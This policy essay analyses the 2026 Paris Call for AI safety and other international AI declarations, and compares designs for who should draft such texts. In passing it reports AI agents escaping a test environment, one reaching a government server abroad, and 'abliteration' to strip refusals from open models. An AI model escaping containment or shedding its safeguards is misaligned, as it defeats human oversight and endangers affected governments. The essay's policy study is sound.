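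Prosecution would probably be a quicker response to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face than a new institution. If it made Californian companies more careful, it would also help a Kenyan ministry more than most sentences in a communiqué. But Kenya cannot bring about a prosecution in the United States or order a safety test there, so the remedy Spielkamp proposes leaves it just as dependent on other governments.

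### How France's few democracies became nine states

Emmanuel Macron had announced the French project on 17 June, at the close of the G7 summit in Evian. He wanted a platform for cooperation between "a few democracies" that would define common standards, and he expected to finish the work in September, according to Medias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. The week before, the Trump administration had cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models. Macron was therefore also worried about access, and warned against "non-cooperation between democracies". Even at a G7 summit, French officials could feel subject to what Pakistan's foreign minister later called gatekeeping.

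No text appeared in September. On 9 November about 50 people met, some at the Élysée and many by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Executives of seven AI companies, some civil-society groups and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, noted that the list of participants included no EU official, although the EU writes much of the law that its member states would have to apply.

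None of the five developing countries that had signed in September was on the list. Bahrain was on it, and its king appoints the government, so France must have dropped the idea of inviting only democracies.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with praise for earlier work, including the company commitments from Seoul and the September Call. It then sets out three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information.

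Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They focus mainly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository.

On responsibility, the signatories commit to complying strictly with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms for shutting them down, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers what happened in July, unlike the September request for tests before deployment. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering an openly released model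 so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address this while keeping the benefits of open models, which matter to Mistral and Hugging Face as businesses and to countries that can't afford to train their own models.

Governments recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is the closest any of these statements comes to the case of the escaped agent that reaches a ministry's server from another continent. But governments only recognise the need, and one reason they give is legal certainty for AI companies.

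In the commitment on information, signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents among companies, among governments, or between the two. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. No clause requires that a government be told when an incident affects its territory.

The September leaders and the Paris signatories dealt with many of the same subjects, but in different terms:

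| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Companies should give evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |
| Countries in other regions | "ensure" access to capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" |
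| International body | Explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Shutdown | No equivalent | Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms |
| Whistleblowers | No equivalent | Governments commit to secure channels |

The November call has weaker wording on most of the subjects the two calls share. That doesn't make the Paris Call worth less, because the leaders in September were mostly asking others to act. Norway loses nothing by demanding tests of models that American companies build. In Paris, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the promises themselves, and a promise qualified by "where appropriate" from the company that runs the model may be more useful than a firm demand from a government that doesn't.

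### Six states on Monday, nine on Tuesday

Two official lists of signatories appeared within a day of each other. The left column comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the right one from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
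|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Sierra Leone was therefore probably missing from the first reports for routine reasons. Its leader took part in the meeting, the list on the Canadian page was marked as "being updated", and the country was on the Dutch list the next morning. Japan and Britain, whose leaders had also taken part, appeared at the same time. The Dutch government dates every signature to 9 November, so the first list may have been incomplete. The three governments may also have needed some hours to clear the text at home. It is unclear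 why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared from the list just as Japan joined it.

By 10 November, every head of state or government who took part in the meeting had signed, but no state from outside it had. There was no sign yet that opening the call to endorsement had made any difference. It is unclear whether others have joined since.

Sierra Leone is a low-income country and the only developing country among the nine. It had signed none of the statements from Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris in 2025, but it had signed the African declaration in Kigali. In the reports of the meeting, France gave no reason for inviting it. One African leader in a video call of fifty people could at most speak for his own government.

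Bessent was the only government participant whose country did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, taking on commitments that their own government had declined to endorse, much as the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had done in Seoul. Letting companies sign therefore helps anyone who wants promises from the firms that build frontier models, because those firms can commit even when their government refuses.

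### Did the companies see it first?

It is not public who wrote the Paris Call or who saw drafts. The Call mentions the Security Council meeting of 23 September, so its final wording existed for at most 47 of the 145 days between Macron's announcement in Evian and the signing.

They also write that "today's discussions" have highlighted three areas of consensus. A text detailed enough to include the word "abliteration" is very unlikely to have been written during a video call, so somebody probably drafted the consensus before the participants discussed it. The wording did change slightly at the very end. In the Canadian copy, which went online before the French one, the list of urgent priorities runs from transparency to risk management. The French and Dutch copies add "verification". A government that wanted the word included or removed had to be on the distribution list that day, though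 one word makes little difference to a non-binding text.

Some of the companies had an early advantage because their executives had met the G7 leaders in Evian in June, when the project began. Ten companies were on the first list of signatories, but the Élysée had counted executives from only seven at the meeting, so some must have got the text another way. The companies had probably read a draft before signing, since lawyers do not normally let a chief executive promise shutdown mechanisms after one conversation. If so, Synthesia, which makes software for AI-generated videos, may have seen the Paris Call before the South African government did, unless France also sent drafts to governments it did not list as participants.

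Company access to the drafters would not be improper in itself. A promise to shut down a model during training is only useful if the developer can keep it, and engineers can tell the drafters what is technically possible. But access also allows a company to ask for phrases such as "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which now qualifies the commitment on independent evaluation. French officials may have written that phrase themselves. A negotiator from a country without a frontier company would still have had good reason to query it, because "existing practices" had just failed to keep agents inside a test environment.

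### A call without teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable for carrying out the commitments or sanctions for breaking them, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The criticism is fair, and a comparison with Seoul strengthens it. In 2024 companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, whereas in Paris they promised to have an off switch without saying what would make them use it. The Élysée presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response. That claim is hard to reconcile with what sixteen companies had signed in Seoul.

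The commitment to follow national safety standards could have some force in countries with strict standards, but it adds nothing in countries that have none. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that she did not read the common framework as a single set of rules.

Reactions from developing countries are harder to find than those from Paris or Berlin. The two texts also give little basis for inferring why leaders signed. Kenya's president may have signed in September because he liked the line about expertise for all regions, or because a fellow leader phoned and signing had no downside for him.

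### What speed bought

Because it was written quickly, the September Call was published two days before the Security Council met on AI. Guterres had taken up the Call's proposal for an institution by then, and seven weeks later the signatories in Paris listed the Call among the work they were building on. A better text in December would have come too late for all of this. The UN's own Dialogue was not due to meet again until May 2027.

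Acting fast in small groups did not bring in the governments with the most influence over frontier AI. Støre had hoped the G7 could help, since agreement there would include the United States. By 10 November only four of the seven (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) had signed the Paris Call. Germany had signed the September call but not the November one, and Italy had signed neither. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, planned to take the subject to the G20 in 2027, which means drafting another text in another forum.

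The larger group was faster. Norway and Finland gathered 20 countries in a week, while France needed almost five months to publish a text with six, although it was also asking for harder things and had to satisfy companies as well as governments. Also in November, the United States and nine partners issued the San Francisco declaration on supply chains. An emergency channel that Washington and Beijing had discussed in September needed only those two governments to agree, but it was still not working, according to VOA (2026).

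The September text is also fairly strong on frontier risk, considering that five developing countries signed it. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had all signed the 2025 Paris statement, which has almost nothing on the subject, and a year and a half later they accepted mandatory testing and verification. The incidents of the summer probably changed some minds. The wording evidently didn't deter these governments, though their signatures don't show what they would have changed if they had helped to write it.

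### Signing afterwards

Both texts were open to new signatories when they appeared. Signing the Paris Call late would require little of Marenza, the invented country with one AI official. Its government would have to protect whistleblowers and work on its liability law, but it has no evaluations to publish and no frontier developer to supervise.

Marenza would not gain much by signing either. Its official can read the public repository whether or not her minister signs. The evaluation network that the signatories want to use is the renamed network of AI safety institutes, and Kenya belongs to it without having signed in Paris. Signing might help Marenza get a warning about an escaped agent, since it could remind the other signatories of what they had all said about sharing information. But the text does not entitle Marenza to a warning, and it is too late for Marenza to add a sentence that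 would.

The best reason to sign is that the drafters left important matters open. They have yet to explore whether there should be a cooperation mechanism for incidents, and what it would cover. Talks on these questions would determine who receives warnings about incidents. A signatory can at least ask to take part, though nothing in the Paris Call guarantees it a place. Talks on the institution proposed in September could be more open still, because the leaders addressed that request to UN members. If those members negotiate it at the UN, Marenza will have a say in the wording even if it never endorses the Call.

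## How wide the drafting should be, in argument and in proposed designs

Marenza would like to see every draft early, and so would most other governments. Researchers have argued since before the Bletchley Park summit about whether small groups write faster and firmer texts, and whether such texts last. In the cases so far, the number of countries has been a poor guide to drafting speed. The most detailed compromise, the two-track model, would give most developing countries less say over frontier AI than they had at Bletchley. Adding a few regional seats to a core group would take little extra time and give them more say.

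### Nine tenths of the computing power

The best argument for a small drafting group is that few governments can carry out the promises that matter most. The United States and China together have about nine tenths of the supercomputing power that the UN's scientific panel counted. If those two agreed to test every frontier model before release, the same promise from the other 191 UN members would cover only the remaining tenth of that computing power.

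*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan's post for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, lists this among three reasons why rich countries prefer to talk among themselves. The others are that small, similar groups agree sooner, and that the rest of the world can adopt their rules later. As examples of later adoption, she cites the EU's data protection law, which many countries copied, and a minimum tax rate first discussed in the OECD and the G20, which grew into a plan with more than 130 countries.

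Neither example fits a summit statement well. The EU can fine companies that break its privacy law, and few companies want to leave its market, whereas a company loses nothing by ignoring a summit statement. The tax plan reached 130 countries because its drafters widened the talks, so it also supports the case for wider drafting.

Speed matters too, because the panel estimates that the tasks AI agents can handle roughly doubled in size during the 160 days the UN needed for its AI resolution. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, puts documented AI risk incidents at about 400 in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. Wider use and better reporting must explain some of that growth. The report concludes that the world needs a framework centred on the UN, so people who agree that the matter is urgent can still disagree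 about who should write the rules.

### Counting pairs

Velasco and colleagues, citing the political scientist David Victor, warn that a large and diverse group makes talks more complex and agreement harder. People often illustrate this by counting the pairs of parties that might disagree, which is n(n−1)/2 for n parties.

| Group | Parties | Pairs | Parties the drafter must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
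| States on the first Paris Call list | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Bletchley Declaration, including the EU | 29 | 406 | 28 |
| New Delhi declaration, later count | 91 | 4,095 | 90 |
| United Nations | 193 | 18,528 | 192 |

From the first row to the last, the number of parties grows by a factor of 32 and the number of pairs by a factor of more than 1,200. If the time needed grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the 16 days between the Bletchley draft and its publication would become about 730 days at the UN. The UN resolution took 160 days, much closer to the 110 days that scaling by the last column gives. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the UN also had to design two institutions, but scaling by pairs clearly overestimates the delay.

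One reason is that governments mostly send their comments to whoever holds the draft, rather than negotiating with every other delegation. Most pairs of governments also have nothing to argue about; Fiji and Moldova, for example, probably wouldn't disagree over a phrase about AI. The third row also counts signatories, many of which may never have seen India's draft while they could still change it.

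Negotiating in blocs reduces the numbers further. Rounding the G77 to 130 members and counting 27 for the EU leaves 36 other UN members. If each bloc negotiates as one party and those 36 negotiate separately, there are 38 parties and 703 pairs. If the 36 also formed four groups, there would be six parties and 15 pairs, the same as in the first row.

Some of the work moves inside the blocs. There are 8,385 possible pairs within a G77 of 130 and 351 within the EU, which with the 703 makes 9,439, about half of the original figure. But the blocs can do this work in parallel, before the host circulates anything. They take up little of the other negotiators' time if they have already agreed on their positions, but can take up a lot if they are still debating them in the final week.

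### One objection is enough

Another argument against large groups, besides delay, is that they may produce weaker sentences. If every government independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence, and a single objection removes it, the sentence has a 74 per cent chance of surviving among six governments, 23 per cent among 29, and less than 1 per cent among 91. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth and depth, because an agreement that includes more countries can require less of them.

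But some governments are much more likely to object than others. Suppose the United States has a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence on testing, and every other government has a 1 per cent chance. With the United States and five others drafting, the sentence survives 48 per cent of the time. Inviting 23 more governments lowers that to 38 per cent. Leaving out the United States but keeping the other 28 raises it to 75 per cent, but the text then lacks the country with most of the computers. If these numbers are roughly right, how many governments are invited matters less than whether one or two powerful ones can accept the sentence. India's apparent concessions to Washington fit that pattern.

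Hosts can keep a single objection from blocking a text by publishing it with a list of supporters, as France did in 2025. They can also ask different things of different countries. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how India and other developing countries pressed for this kind of differentiation in the Paris climate talks of 2015. Under the agreement, developed countries should take the lead with absolute cuts in emissions, while developing countries are only encouraged to move in that direction. In an AI statement, hosts could likewise ask governments with frontier companies to test models, and all governments to report incidents.

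This has its own drawback. India was the world's third largest emitter when it won softer terms for developing countries. Similarly, a country could accept the lighter duties in an AI text because it has no frontier company, then have one three years later.

A narrow subject also makes it easier for a large group to agree. Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope. Every UN member eventually joined it. So 193 governments might agree more easily on a statement about how to report an escaped AI agent than 30 would on a statement about AI in general.

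### Will governments keep to rules they did not write?

Adan's main argument for inclusion is that AI capabilities spread. A government that doesn't matter to frontier safety today may matter in ten years, and with some dangers, one careless country can put everyone at risk. If it let someone publish a biological design tool useful for making weapons, people everywhere could download it. She therefore wants developing countries involved before the first agreements set a framing they will later reject.

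Her evidence that exclusion causes failure comes from two economic agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She says both "seemingly faltered" because they bred mistrust among the countries left out. Mistrust may have contributed, but both also lost support among the countries that were included. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Including more developing countries would not have removed these objections.

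Podar, Baffour and colleagues, eleven young campaigners from the organisation Encode, give a third example in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written before the 2025 Paris summit. They point to the UN's migration compact, from which several governments withdrew. The example shows that an agreement needs broad support. It also shows that open drafting doesn't guarantee that support, since every UN member state could take part in negotiating the compact.

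Nobody has yet compared how well governments kept their promises when they helped write an AI text and when they only signed it. The comparison would be hard to make because the texts commit governments to so little. The claim about later compliance therefore rests on analogies, and these are mixed.

### Safe havens

Podar and colleagues also argue that companies will exploit countries with weak AI rules. They compare this to the 1980s and 1990s, when companies shipped toxic waste from rich countries to poor ones with weaker environmental laws. The waste trade led to the Basel Convention, a binding treaty. A company has no reason to move abroad to avoid a non-binding summit statement, so this argument applies only to the laws or treaties that might follow.

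Abungu and colleagues give more technical detail. They list four situations in which a developing country's own laws would affect the danger from advanced AI:

- It builds supercomputers large enough to train such systems.
- It has data centres that developers elsewhere use for training through the cloud.
- Developers release powerful models openly, and someone in the country alters them.
- Its workers rate a model's answers, which many developers use to train models to behave as intended.

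The third has the best evidence. In 2023 researchers built the chatbot Vicuna by training Meta's openly available LLaMA model on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Abungu and colleagues note that more targeted tests found a larger gap, because such copies tend to pick up the better model's style more than its knowledge. Even so, people in almost any country could make an open model much more useful on a modest budget.

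The technical argument is strongest for countries that hosts already invite, so it doesn't show that all developing countries should help to draft. The paper's main examples are India and Singapore. India has been at every summit, and Singapore is a rich country that was already in the small session at Bletchley. In a ranking of AI capacity that the paper cites, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last, at 62nd.

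The authors also say that their claims about international rules rely mainly on analogy. They credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, with making the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more balanced through the treaty's review conferences, and the G77 with getting decisions by consensus in the UN's trade and development conference. These countries had a formal role in both settings, which they don't have in an AI summit. Consensus also allows a single objection to remove a sentence.

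### Knowledge and fairness

The claim about local knowledge has stronger support. Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy sorts risks differently from the EU's AI law. The strategy's four groups include environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten the water supply, and risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. A drafter in Brussels could have thought of these but had less reason to. Podar and colleagues give an older example from Kenya, where the mobile payment service M-PESA helped lift 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed users to new kinds of fraud. Kenyan regulators had to deal with both effects before most others did.

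This is evidence that officials from different places know about different harms. Their knowledge can improve a summit statement only if someone asks them in time, and so far there is no public record of a developing country's officials getting such a sentence into a summit text that other governments drafted.

The argument from fairness doesn't depend on this kind of evidence. If a system released in one country can mislead voters or put people out of work in another, Adan thinks the second country should have a say in the rules. Someone who accepts this would want wide drafting even if it made the text a little worse. The argument doesn't settle how much worse would be acceptable, or whether a country can have its say through a regional delegate.

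Adan also warned in 2023 that if rich countries excluded developing ones, rivals such as China would fill the gap. China was trying to do so. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that around 40 states, mainly developing countries, took part in workshops on China's AI governance initiative, though the full list was never official. But many countries, such as Indonesia, join both Chinese and Western efforts, so a seat at a summit probably wouldn't stop them from joining Chinese ones.

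### The two-track model

Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to stay focused on the most capable systems while still admitting more countries. They proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and the alignment of national regulations, and Track 2 would cover how advanced AI can serve the public interest.

Countries would enter Track 1 by meeting criteria that the members review from time to time. The memo suggests four: national AI capabilities, legal authority over companies that develop leading systems, a concentration of expert talent, and "established or developing regulatory frameworks". On that basis it names 16 possible members:

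- in Europe, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates;
- in North America, Canada and the United States.

The list contains all eleven participants in the governments' small session at Bletchley, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. China and India are the only developing countries on it, and there are none from Africa or Latin America.

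The criteria would permit a longer list. Okolo and Raji describe a Brazilian bill that classifies AI systems by risk, requires an assessment before release and sets penalties, which surely counts as a developing regulatory framework. Velasco and colleagues mention geographical diversity elsewhere in the memo as a factor in choosing the smaller group, but leave it out of the four criteria.

Track 1 would have most of the power. Its members would set their own agenda through a steering committee, choose the hosts, and help decide who joins Track 2. The memo recommends that governments, if they issue political declarations, "focus political efforts on Track 1". Track 2 could still produce other results, and the host would set Track 2's agenda.

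This would give most developing countries a smaller role than they had at Bletchley. Ten of them agreed to the declaration there, which included a paragraph on catastrophic harm, but under the suggested list only two would have a part in a similar text. A government such as Kenya's could discuss AI in schools and hospitals but not who should warn it about an escaped AI agent. The leading AI companies, however, would have a place in Track 1, as observers if only countries could be members.

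The hosting rules have a similar effect. Velasco and colleagues want the summit to rotate between regions where feasible, with local Track 1 members bidding to host. Africa and Latin America have no member on the Track 1 list, so the rotation would never reach them. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so under these rules it could not have bid for the 2027 summit.

The model improves on the current system in some ways. It would put the United States and China in the same drafting group, which Britain did not do on the second day of its summit. Published criteria would also give an excluded government something to work towards, whereas now its inclusion depends on the next host. The model was not intended to silence developing countries. The paper recommends regular contact with the UN and says that the summits' results should address those countries' needs.

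The memo doesn't explain how a country outside Track 1 would get a need into that track's text. The division into tracks rests on the assumption that countries without frontier companies care mainly about AI's benefits, but Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council the opposite. Sumaya Nur Adan is one of the memo's thirty authors, as is Henry de Zoete, who was one of Britain's lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. The memo warns that not every author agrees with every recommendation, so her name on it doesn't mean she changed her mind.

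Track 1 might not be fast either. It has 120 pairs of parties, compared with 406 at Bletchley, but one of those pairs is the United States and China. Neither country signed the calls of September and November 2026, and a smaller drafting group would not by itself have changed that.

### Other ways to divide the work

The table judges the main designs by what they would do for a country like Marenza.

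| Design | Speed | Influence on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The host chooses | Fast | None, unless the host shares the draft |
| Two tracks | Fast if Washington and Beijing agree | None on frontier AI |
| Core group plus guests | Fairly fast | Some, if guests see the draft with the core group |
| Regional seats | A few days longer, if regions prepare | Indirect, but guaranteed |
| Open comment period | One or two weeks | Slight, unless the host must reply |
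| Funded delegations | No delay | Considerable if the text is still open, otherwise none |
| Fast text, scheduled redraft | Fastest first version | Late, and limited by the first version |
| All UN members | Months | A right to propose wording |

The G20 already has a core group with guests. Velasco and colleagues consider this "blended model" and foresee tension between the permanent members and the guests. Marenza's difficulty is that it might be a guest one year and absent the next, when the sentence it proposed comes up again.

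Regional seats would solve that. Suppose the 16 members of Track 1 added one delegate each for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands. That would make 22 parties and 231 pairs, still far fewer than at Bletchley. Regional seats may have other problems, but they would not make the group too large to work.

Deciding who speaks for a region is harder. Africa and Southeast Asia are best prepared, because the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, both adopted common texts on AI in 2024. Their delegates would need to consult only on what those texts don't cover. According to Okolo and Raji, Latin American governments have a working group, led by Chile, that proposed an intergovernmental council on AI. In South Asia, India would have its own place, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and their neighbours would have to agree on a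 delegate. Regional delegates would also not satisfy Barbados, which wants every state to have a say.

An open comment period is easy to add. At Bletchley, invited governments had nine days to comment on the draft, and Britain could have shown it to everyone else during the same period. If 192 governments had each sent three suggestions, a team of ten British officials could have read all 576 in little more than a working day, at ten minutes each. Negotiating suggestions takes much longer than reading them, though, and a host under pressure may ignore most of them. Requiring the host to publish a short reason for each rejection would help.

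Hickok and colleagues want a standard procedure of this kind for campaigners and academics, with a clear way to combine their submissions. They also suggest "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, which is nearly the opposite of dividing a summit in two. Mingled tracks could give campaigners more influence, but governments are unlikely to trade concessions in front of them, so some of the bargaining would move elsewhere.

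Funding helps governments that are already included in the drafting. Okolo and Raji recommend travel support and training for officials, and want regional working groups with "real decision-making power". They suggest that developing countries set up some of the funds themselves. A paid flight gets Marenza's official to the meeting, but while she is there nobody is doing her other work on telecoms and postal treaties. A second official would help Marenza more than the flight. Velasco and colleagues prefer annual summits, partly because they think more frequent ones are hardest on the countries with the fewest resources.

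### Writing quickly and reopening the text

In an emergency, a host could let a small group write the first version and promise to reopen it on a fixed date. Norway and Finland could have published their call in September 2026 with a line inviting all UN members to propose changes when the UN's Dialogue on AI meets on 3 May 2027. The text would have been public just as early, and Marenza would have had seven months to prepare.

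Podar and colleagues propose a modest version of this, in which the hosts would ask governments that did not attend a summit for their views on the results and for items for the next agenda. The network of AI safety institutes could run parallel consultations at the UN's telecommunications agency. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are a more formal precedent, since they gave states without nuclear weapons regular occasions to press for changes. But the treaty's basic bargain has stayed the same, which fits Adan's warning that early agreements can lock in a framing.

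So a redraft is a poor substitute for early access if governments have time to provide that access. A redraft also needs someone to convene it. The summit series has no secretariat, and the next host may have no interest in reopening a text that another country wrote. A promise to redraft will probably lapse unless it specifies a date and the people responsible.

### Why signatures don't measure influence

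People will want to know whether the design a host picks has worked, and signatures are the easiest thing to count. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) compares countries on six pillars, including international participation. An index that measures participation by the number of declarations a country has signed is measuring endorsement. This is useful because a government that signs every text on AI safety is at least willing to be seen supporting it.

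A score based on signatures doesn't reliably measure a country's part in drafting. Kenya would score well because it has signed at least four of the summit texts and calls since 2023, but no public record shows that it changed the wording of any of them. The five Latin American countries that helped to draft the Council of Europe's AI convention would get no credit until they signed it. Britain would lose a point for refusing to sign in Paris, even if its officials had rewritten half the draft.

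A developing country's absence from a summit is just as ambiguous. Podar and colleagues list three possible reasons for it: the host didn't invite the country, the country lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda held little of interest to it. Each reason needs a different remedy, but a list of signatories doesn't show which one applies.

Okolo and Raji recommend clear measures of inclusion in international work on AI and a way for countries to complain when the process fails. A host could provide useful measures with almost no effort by publishing the date each government received the draft, the number of changes it proposed and the number accepted. Governments might object to revealing which changes they had asked for, but even with only the dates, readers would learn more than they can from a list of signatures.

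### Geneva and the G20 in 2027

Switzerland has the next chance to try one of these designs, at the Geneva summit in June 2027. It has announced open preparatory events but has not yet said publicly who will write the host draft, or which governments will see it and when. Hickok and colleagues report that the United Arab Emirates says it will co-host, although this was unconfirmed in March 2026.

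Hickok and colleagues fear that participation from developing countries, especially by campaigners and academics, might drop in Geneva without a dedicated effort to prevent it. Governments should find it easier to take part, since most sent delegations to the UN's Dialogue there in July 2026 and many keep permanent missions in the city. Geneva also suits Velasco and colleagues' preference for neutral venues, which they think help attract the major AI powers.

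If Switzerland had a draft ready by the Dialogue's second session, in New York, its officials could give it to every delegation there. The session ends on 4 May, about seven weeks before the summit, which would leave more time for revisions than Britain had before Bletchley. Switzerland would have to accept that the draft would leak almost immediately.

Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek global standards for AI. The G20 has 21 members, about as many as Track 1 would have with six regional seats. Eight are developing countries (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye), and the African Union is also a member. Sherpas from all nine can negotiate the leaders' text by right, whatever the host thinks of their views on frontier AI. The DR Congo could work through the African Union, but it would first have to persuade the other African governments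 to take up its request.

This is a better starting point for developing countries than the two-track list, but the United States is also a member and has rejected global rules. Britain could weaken the text until the Trump administration accepts it, or adopt a stronger one without American support, as South Africa did in Johannesburg. It has not said publicly which it prefers. Pakistan, Barbados and Belize will have no seat unless Britain invites them as guests.
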